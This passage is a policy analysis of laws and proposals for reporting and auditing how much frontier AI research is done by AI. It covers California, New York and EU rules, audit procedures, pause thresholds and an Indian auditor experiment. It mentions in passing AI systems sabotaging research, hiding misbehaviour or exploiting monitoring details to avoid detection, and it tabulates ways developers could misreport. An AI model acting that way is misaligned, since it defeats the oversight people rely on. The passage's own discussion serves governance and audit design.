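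The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition does not include faster research, so a developer whose AI share rose from 26% to 60% would have to mention the rise only if it had linked the rise to one of those dangers in its own assessment. On a literal reading, a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise.

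Developers must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risks, but only when they make the model available to others. A model used only inside the company would not trigger this duty, even if it had led research there for six months.

The public can't see the quarterly summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel through which developers submit them, and the act limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES has to review reports of critical safety incidents, but the act requires neither a review of the summaries nor an outside audit.

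Under the act, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Reporting an AI share of 49% when the true figure was 53% would break this rule only if the figure counted as a statement about one of those subjects. A false claim about how much AI speeds up research would be easier to challenge at Anthropic, because its policy has a threshold for that acceleration. The act also protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would help a developer that had lowered its reported share by changing the definition in a defensible way.

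Two more California laws, signed on 9 September 2026, could make qualified auditors easier to find. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

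SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor. The audits it defines test the controls a company needs to comply with state law. State law doesn't require developers to report how much of their AI research is done by AI, so an auditor could complete an audit without examining that share. Designated auditors will report to the legislature every year, but on their own methods and funding. A developer that commissions an audit gets one modest benefit, which is that a court can consider the audit if someone later sues over harm from the AI system.

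### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the Act requires developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks and to provide confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from that use.

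Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. If auditors just have to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will examine the share of research done by AI only where the framework uses that figure, and none of the three best-known frameworks does.

The European rules come closest to requiring disclosure of automated research. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Under the code, a developer's report on a model has to describe how people have used the model and will use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report goes to the EU's AI Office. A developer could probably satisfy this requirement with a paragraph about coding agents, because the code doesn't require a percentage. Toner and colleagues also warn that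 the act may not cover internal use outside the EU, which would leave out most of the research at American companies.

The penalties differ by a factor of hundreds. In the earlier example, continuing past a pause threshold was worth $2 billion to the developer, which had a 20% chance of being caught. The table multiplies each maximum penalty by that chance, assuming that reporting a false AI share breaks the law at all and that the developer has annual revenue of $40 billion.

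| Rule | Who sees reports on internal use | Who can check them | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | The state, without a required audit | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act | State officials | The state, without a required audit | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $600,000 |
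| EU AI Act | AI Office | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $240 million |

The state penalties would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be caught. The European fine is large enough for a board to notice but still far below the expected gain. All three laws would be more likely to deter a company that feared the publicity more than the fine.

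Six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and legally unenforceable. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory could ask its auditor to verify how much of its AI research is done by AI, but nobody could compel it to do so or to publish the result.

### What the companies have asked for

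In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI said it would keep publishing such information even without a legal requirement, while protecting its security and proprietary information. It did not say which measure companies should track, and its account of agent use that month did not give the share of research done by AI.

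Anthropic made the more specific proposal that other developers regularly publish measurements like its automation index. Readers could then track the same measure across the industry, if the developers agreed on tasks, weights and raters. But if publication is voluntary, a company can stop once the figure becomes inconvenient. A legal duty to publish would remove that option, though someone would still have to define the measure.

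### Which measurements should governments collect?

Chan and colleagues make the most detailed proposal, a set of 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers. None of the metrics is the share of research done by AI, but several measure how well people still oversee the research.

The authors suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing the results as totals for the whole industry. They name four promising candidates:

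| Metric | What a developer would report | How sensitive the authors consider it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions about training runs, computing budgets and releases | High |
| Subversion incidents | How often, and how seriously, AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing | How much computing went to each activity, including internal agents | High |
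| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Moderate |

Companies would track more than this for their own use. One of the easier metrics is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing production code or launching a training run. An auditor could compare the list with the access settings on the company's computers, which would be simpler than judging who led a task. However, the list would not show how often agents used their permissions.

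The authors admit that many of these metrics detect automation only after it has happened. They also describe a case in which the metrics would give little warning. If AI did almost everything in a research programme except choose its direction, and that task held back the rest, automating it would hardly change the metrics but could accelerate progress dramatically. An AI share would have the same weakness unless its weights reflected the bottleneck.

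Publishing only industry-wide figures would help keep each company's share confidential, but it could also hide large differences between companies. If four developers of equal size had AI shares of 20%, 25%, 30% and 65%, the published average would be 35%, and nobody outside government would know that one company was far above a 50% threshold. Confidentiality would also be weak when there are few companies, because if the average covered only two developers, each could work out the other's share from the average and its own. Industry-wide figures would be more suitable for a rule under which all developers pause together than for one that applies to each company separately.

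METR made an earlier and simpler proposal in its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission on the US government's planned AI strategy. It recommended measuring research automation at leading developers and in other critical industries. The government might ask developers for the ratio of their research spending on computing to their spending on labour. That ratio can be high simply because training is expensive, as the accounts of Anthropic and its Chinese competitors showed, so its change over time would be more useful than its level.

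METR also wanted federal statisticians to add questions about automation to existing surveys. The Census Bureau, for example, already asks tens of thousands of firms about AI every two weeks. Such surveys could show research automation spreading through the economy. They would be much less useful for a pause threshold, because a handful of AI developers would barely affect the results, and publishing their answers separately would identify the developers.

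Toner and colleagues suggest an indicator closer to an AI share, the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve "first authorship", the main credit on a scientific paper. If a developer made 40 improvements to its next model and AI deserved the main credit for 6, the share would be 15%. Thousands of small coding tasks could inflate a count of tasks but not this share. But the sample would be small, and researchers already argue about first authorship when all the authors are human.

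The workshop did not settle whether disclosure should be compulsory. Toner and colleagues list several ways for the US government to get information without a new law, including invited testimony and voluntary partnerships with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If those failed, the government might use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to share information privately. Neither approach would reach developers outside US jurisdiction, for whom the workshop report mentions intelligence collection.

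### Fifteen questions about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues ask what a developer should disclose about the models it uses for sensitive internal work, such as research, generating training data and maintaining its core systems. They include models that the public can also use. This matters for reporting the share of research done by AI, because a rule limited to unreleased models would not cover research done by a model already on sale.

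One proposal contains 15 questions for developers in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Several are about automation. Developers would report which kinds of work the models do, how long they typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and how much of the company's internal AI use they account for.

The authors recognise that companies may resist answering all 15, so they pick out four that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

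- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safety measures apply to the internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last of these is the most useful to report alongside an AI share. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training process in a quarter. AI writes 900 of them, and human experts review 700 of the 1,000. The experts then reviewed at least 600 of the AI-written changes, but up to 300 may have gone unreviewed. A second developer with the same 90% AI share might review every change. The first has lost more control over its research, but the AI share alone would not show the difference. The developer would also have to describe how changes are reviewed, since reviewers can approve them without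 checking carefully.

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in each new model's system card because research continues between releases and some internal work never contributes to a particular product. A quarterly deadline is also easier to enforce than a duty to report "significant" changes, because the developer would have to recognise those changes itself.

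### Objections to disclosure

Developers' main objection is that disclosure helps competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to METR's report. The objection is stronger for a breakdown by type of work than for the overall AI share. A rival that learned a company's share was 40% would know that automation was working there, but not how to copy it. A breakdown showing that AI led 80% of the work on training data but 5% of the work on model design would show rivals where agents were most productive. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only general descriptions and give the details to regulators or outside reviewers, under confidentiality agreements where necessary.

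Even a figure without technical details could encourage a race, because a developer that saw a competitor move computing power towards internal agents might do the same. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing a trend without the underlying amounts. For example, a developer could set its January use at 100 and report 180 for June, without revealing how many chips it had. Rivals would still see the growth, so this protects trade secrets better than it discourages racing.

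Delayed figures would also be less useful to competitors, but they would work poorly for enforcing a threshold. Anthropic's reported share rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August 2026, or roughly four points a month. At that pace, a share of 40% would rise to about 52% during a three-month delay. Regulators would therefore need the current figure even if it were published later.

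Security is a better reason to withhold descriptions of safeguards than to withhold the share of research done by AI. An attacker, or an AI system trying to avoid detection, could exploit the details of a company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues distinguish these details from general information about how a developer trains its models to behave well, which usually reveals no specific weakness. Similarly, a company could say publicly whether AI systems may change production code on their own and show the complete permission list only to an auditor.

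The three audiences could receive different parts of the same report:

| Audience | What it could receive | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The AI share, its definition, the margin of error and the hours at each automation level | Anyone can compare reports and question a change of definition | Competitors see it too, and readers can't check it against the records |
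| Government, in confidence | Current figures by team, computing use and incidents | Officials can compare companies and act before publication | The public can't tell whether officials understood the figures or acted on them |
| Auditors only | Transcripts, code history, sampled tasks and the raters' errors | Someone independent can recalculate the share | Everyone else has to trust the auditor's conclusion |

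Companies still have a reason to resist confidential reporting, because a regulator who reads a private report may find their practices unacceptable. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers benefit when someone finds a problem early. That is probably true of a faulty safeguard, but a developer might see no benefit in learning that it has crossed a pause threshold.

They also think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. This seems too optimistic when the reported figure could halt a company's most valuable work. The record helps only if someone eventually discovers the truth. California's law helps somewhat, since a developer that redacts a document it publishes under the act must explain the type of redaction and keep the full version for five years. The authors acknowledge that reports are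 hard to verify from outside, and point to METR's first assessment of internal risk across several companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Reporting also takes time, though Charnock and colleagues don't estimate how much. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. Verifying an AI share would add a recurring cost. If each audit needed 2,000 human ratings at half an hour each, raters would work 1,000 hours. At $4,000 per eight-hour day, that comes to $500,000 a report, or $2 million a year for four reports. A company that spends billions on research could afford this, but a small developer might struggle, which is one argument for limiting the duty to large developers.

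A duty to report can also discourage measurement. If a law requires companies to share whatever assessments they make, they can most easily avoid an embarrassing result by not making the assessment. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar worry, that companies may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish what they find. A law on the AI share would therefore have to require companies to measure it as well as publish the result.

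False precision is the hardest objection to answer. A figure of 26% looks exact, but a different cut-off between automation levels could raise it above 90%. Publishing the definition and a margin of error would help, but the margin covers only errors in sampling and rating, and readers could still mistake one defensible definition for the only one. Toner and colleagues warn that fixed requirements can become outdated as understanding improves, so writing a detailed definition into a statute would make the problem worse. A statute could instead require the report and leave the definition to a standards body that revises it on set dates. California will soon have something close to such a body, because SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups on audit standards. These groups will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and could choose to address the AI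 share of research.

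## Could an audit tell whether a pause threshold has been crossed?

Once a standards body has settled the definition, an auditor still has to measure a particular company against it accurately enough to justify stopping the company's research. Logs, accounts and interviews each cover only part of the work, so the auditor needs all three. The definition has to be fixed before the audit, and the developer must not know beforehand which records the auditor will read, because otherwise it could influence the result.

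### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose the threshold is 50% of work hours at level 4, and a developer reports 41% for July to September. An invented audit might go like this:

1. Before July, the developer and the auditor freeze the definition. This includes the task list, the weights, the cut-off between levels, the rule for failed work and the boundary of the company, including contractors and affiliates.
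2. During the quarter, the developer deposits a hash of its records every day, so that the auditor can detect later edits.
3. After the last deposit, the auditor draws 400 pieces of work at random from the complete list. Longer tasks get a proportionally higher chance of selection, so the AI-led share of the sample estimates the AI-led share of hours.
4. Two people rate each piece without seeing the developer's rating or each other's. The auditor corrects the result for how often such raters make mistakes on test cases and gets 44%.
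5. The auditor compares the transcripts with the computing accounts. The transcripts explain only 90% of the computing power that internal agents used.
6. The auditor asks staff about the gap. Two engineers separately describe a data-generation tool that keeps no transcripts. It did work worth 500 hours, all of it AI-led, which was missing from the list of 10,000 hours.
7. The auditor adds the 500 hours to AI's part and to the total. AI led 4,900 of 10,500 hours, or 47%, and the auditor publishes that figure with a range of about 40% to 53%.

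The auditor interviews staff late in the audit so that she can ask about specific discrepancies. She should also interview some staff chosen at random, because work that left no trace in any record won't show up as a discrepancy.

Step 5 looks feasible, since Anthropic already sorts some of its computing by purpose. According to Business Today, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research done by AI agents, the share was about 12%. An auditor would still have to check that the computing was sorted correctly.

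The auditor should be free to publish the final range, whatever else the developer redacts, just as METR was free to state its main conclusions.

### Which evidence would reveal which change?

A developer can lower its share by reclassifying work, and each method leaves traces in different places.

| Change | What would probably reveal it | What would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Read "leads" more strictly | Blind re-rating under the frozen definition | Computing accounts, because the agents use the same computing power under either reading |
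| Credit the person who approved the work | Transcripts, which contain the person's instructions and corrections | Code history, which names the approver in any case |
| Move work to product or safety teams | Code history, if the team's changes still enter the training code | A sample drawn only from the research teams' list |
| Move work to contractors or affiliates | Payments to outside firms, and interviews | The developer's own transcripts |
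| Add human tasks | Comparison with the frozen task list | Blind re-rating, because people really did the added tasks |
| Leave out unreleased models | Computing accounts broken down by model | A sample drawn only from tools that run released models |

Blind re-rating is the most direct check on the ratings, but it would miss four of the six changes if the auditor drew the sample from an incomplete or padded list. No row in the table covers a definition that already favoured the developer when everyone agreed to freeze it. In that case, all the evidence would support the reported number.

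### How close to 50% is too close?

The hypothetical audit's estimate was 47%. Whether the developer should stop depends on how large the error in that estimate might be and which mistake people most want to avoid.

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a measurement. If the true share were 50%, it would be 2.5 percentage points for 400 randomly drawn pieces and perfect raters. Correcting for raters with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would raise it to about 3.6 points, and uncertainty about those two rates could raise it to 4.

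If a developer is truly at 50%, its readings will scatter around 50% in a bell curve. One reading in twenty will fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value:

*50 − 1.645 × 4 = 43.4*

To keep the chance of missing a developer whose true share is 50% to 5%, a regulator therefore has to stop any developer with a reading of 43.4% or higher. But a developer whose true share is 43.4% will get such a reading half the time, and will have to stop even though it is more than six points below the threshold. The table gives the chance that a single audit would stop a developer under this rule and two more lenient ones.

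| True AI share | Act at 43.4% | Act at 50% | Act at 56.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 43.4% | 50% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 56.6% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

Given the reading of 47%, the developer would have to pause only under the strictest rule. Choosing that rule implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone with no prior idea of the true share who saw a reading of exactly 43.4% would put the chance that the developer had reached 50% at about 5%. Requiring a pause at that reading is justified only if missing a crossing is at least 19 times as bad as pausing unnecessarily (95 ÷ 5). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should require a pause at a reading of 50%.

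Repeated audits make wrongful stops more likely. Under the strictest rule, a developer whose true share stayed at 40% for a year would have a 58% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly audits, if the audits' errors were independent. The regulator could require a second sample to confirm a failure. That would cut the chance of a wrongful stop in each audit from 20% to 4%, but it would roughly double the chance of missing a true share of 50%, from 5% to 10%. Drawing and rating the second sample would also take time.

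### Why delay can matter more than sampling error

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't make the data any newer. While automation is rising, an old reading will also tend to be too low, whereas random error can make it too high or too low.

At the recent pace of Anthropic's index, about 25 points in six months, a report three months old would be about 12 points behind, which is three times the standard error of 4 points. To allow for both problems, a regulator would have to act on a three-month-old reading of about 31%:

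*50 − 6.6 (random error) − 12.5 (delay) = 30.9*

This affects how an auditor should spend her budget. Suppose she can either rate 1,600 pieces once a quarter, with a standard error of 2 points, or 400 pieces every month, with a standard error of 4. If the results are three months old by the time of the next large audit, and one month old by the time of the next small one, the margins are:

| | Large quarterly audit | Small monthly audit |
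|---|---|---|
| Allowance for random error | 3.3 points | 6.6 points |
| Allowance for delay | 12.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Reading at which to act | 34% | 39% |

The small monthly audits would give the developer five more percentage points of room for the same level of protection. If the share rose by only one point a month, the large quarterly audit would be slightly better, with a line at about 44%, compared with 42% for the monthly audits.

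The pace is a guess based on two readings of one company's index. The share could also jump if a better model moved much of the level 3 work to level 4 at once. Between audits, a regulator could watch something quicker to count, such as the computing power internal agents use, and order an early audit if it rose sharply.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

If the pause threshold is 50%, an auditor who hopes to be rehired by the developer has a reason to find 49% instead of 51%. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit.

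Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The system already had safeguards that sound strict. Auditors could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they faced losing their certification if they filed inaccurate reports.

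The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
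- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had put 73% of these plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. The false figures clustered just below a threshold, as they did with the French firms that declared 49 employees. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

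The new system made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of better auditors choosing to join it. Plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. But some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system put 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

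Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. They argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor.

In a similar system for AI developers, each developer could pay a levy into a pool, and a public body would assign the auditor and set the fee. A second team would re-rate a fifth of the sample without warning. If the ratings for one developer cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier estimate, the second team would add about $400,000. California's SB 813 doesn't go nearly as far, since it lets the company choose and pay its auditor.

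Several things would be harder than in Gujarat. A second technician can measure the same chimney again, but two honest raters may disagree about who led a task. A bonus for accuracy might therefore reward auditors for guessing what the second team will say. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations could audit a leading AI developer. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if there were only two candidates and one had a conflict of interest. Developers would also want to keep out anyone they didn't trust with their secrets. The public body could let them object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as ties to a competitor, without letting them pick a replacement.

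Gujarat also had a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at least once at about 10% of the plants. The plants probably reduced their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An honest audit of a developer would have much less effect if nobody could order a pause.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but the developer still controls access. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR's reviewers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". But under a voluntary arrangement, a developer approaching a pause threshold could invite a more lenient reviewer or none at all.

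### The case against a binding threshold

Even an independent auditor with perfect records would have to use someone's definition of the AI share. In the invented month described earlier, the share ranged from 23% to 90% depending on the counting rule. This 67-point range is far wider than the margin for random error, and more sampling can't narrow it. A developer ordered to stop at 51% could truthfully say that an equally reasonable rule gave 35%. The regulator could answer only that everyone had agreed to the rule that gave 51%.

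It is also unclear what any particular share means for safety. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might proceed:

| Model | What happens as AI does more of the research | What a pause at 50% would do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain in productivity speeds up the next, and remaining bottlenecks soon give way | Might prevent a runaway acceleration, or come too late |
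| Fizzle | The share keeps rising, but the research yields too little to sustain faster progress | Would stop work that was going to level off |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest, so people stay closely involved | Would stop progress that was still manageable |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Would stop research in which people were still central |

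The last column is an inference from their descriptions. A share of 50% could occur under any of the four models, so a regulator couldn't determine which one applies from that measurement alone. The measurement would also come late, because data on how companies use AI lags behind automation.

Mistakes in either direction are serious. A wrongful pause could cost a developer billions of dollars and permanently end its lead, and it would give every other developer a reason to oppose the rule. A missed crossing could let a feedback loop begin while the official figure still looked safe. Together, these risks are a strong argument against any rule that automatically stops a company based on one percentage.

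A threshold on research speed would track the danger more closely, but it has a similar problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's own threshold is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. If estimates of the speedup had errors about as large as those in METR's benchmark estimate, a regulator that wanted only a 5% chance of missing a true doubling would have to act when the estimate showed roughly a 1.5-fold speedup. METR had eleven weeks of access and still did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

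### Alarms and the burden of proof

Defenders of a threshold can reply that the share could be one of three alarms rather than the only test, alongside the speed-up and a measure of how well people still oversee the research. To assess oversight, Chan and colleagues use the idea of an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. A developer could estimate the gap from the proportion of AI-written code with defects that human reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues say that a rise in such defects would be especially concerning if AI use in high-stakes decisions also rose.

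Suppose each alarm has a 95% chance of sounding when there is real danger and a 20% chance of sounding when there is none. If a pause requires at least two of the three alarms to sound, and their errors are independent, the chance of missing real danger falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of a wrongful pause falls from 20% to 10%. But all three alarms would rely on the developer's data, so their errors would not be fully independent, and a company that falsified its records could keep all three from sounding.

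The response could also come in stages. A first alarm might require a full audit within weeks and bar the developer from running more research agents in the meantime. Only a second alarm would trigger a pause. Mistakes in measuring the share would then do much less harm. Anthropic's speed threshold also calls for measures milder than a pause. 80,000 Hours reports that by the time the company reaches it, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

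Another reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer, allowing it to expand automated research only while it can show that AI's share is below 50%. With complete records and a standard error of 4 points, the highest acceptable reading would again be 43.4%, but the developer would now benefit from better measurement. If it cut its standard error to 2 points, it could continue up to 46.7%. Gaps in the records would also count against it, giving it a strong reason to find missing transcripts. If it showed that AI led 40% of the work but could not say who led another 5%, the rule would count that 5% as AI-led, and the resulting 45% would be too high at a standard error of 4 points.

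This rule would leave the definition as disputed as before, and it would sometimes stop a developer whose models were safe. Anthropic would probably have failed such a test if it had relied only on its February 2026 risk report, although METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence.
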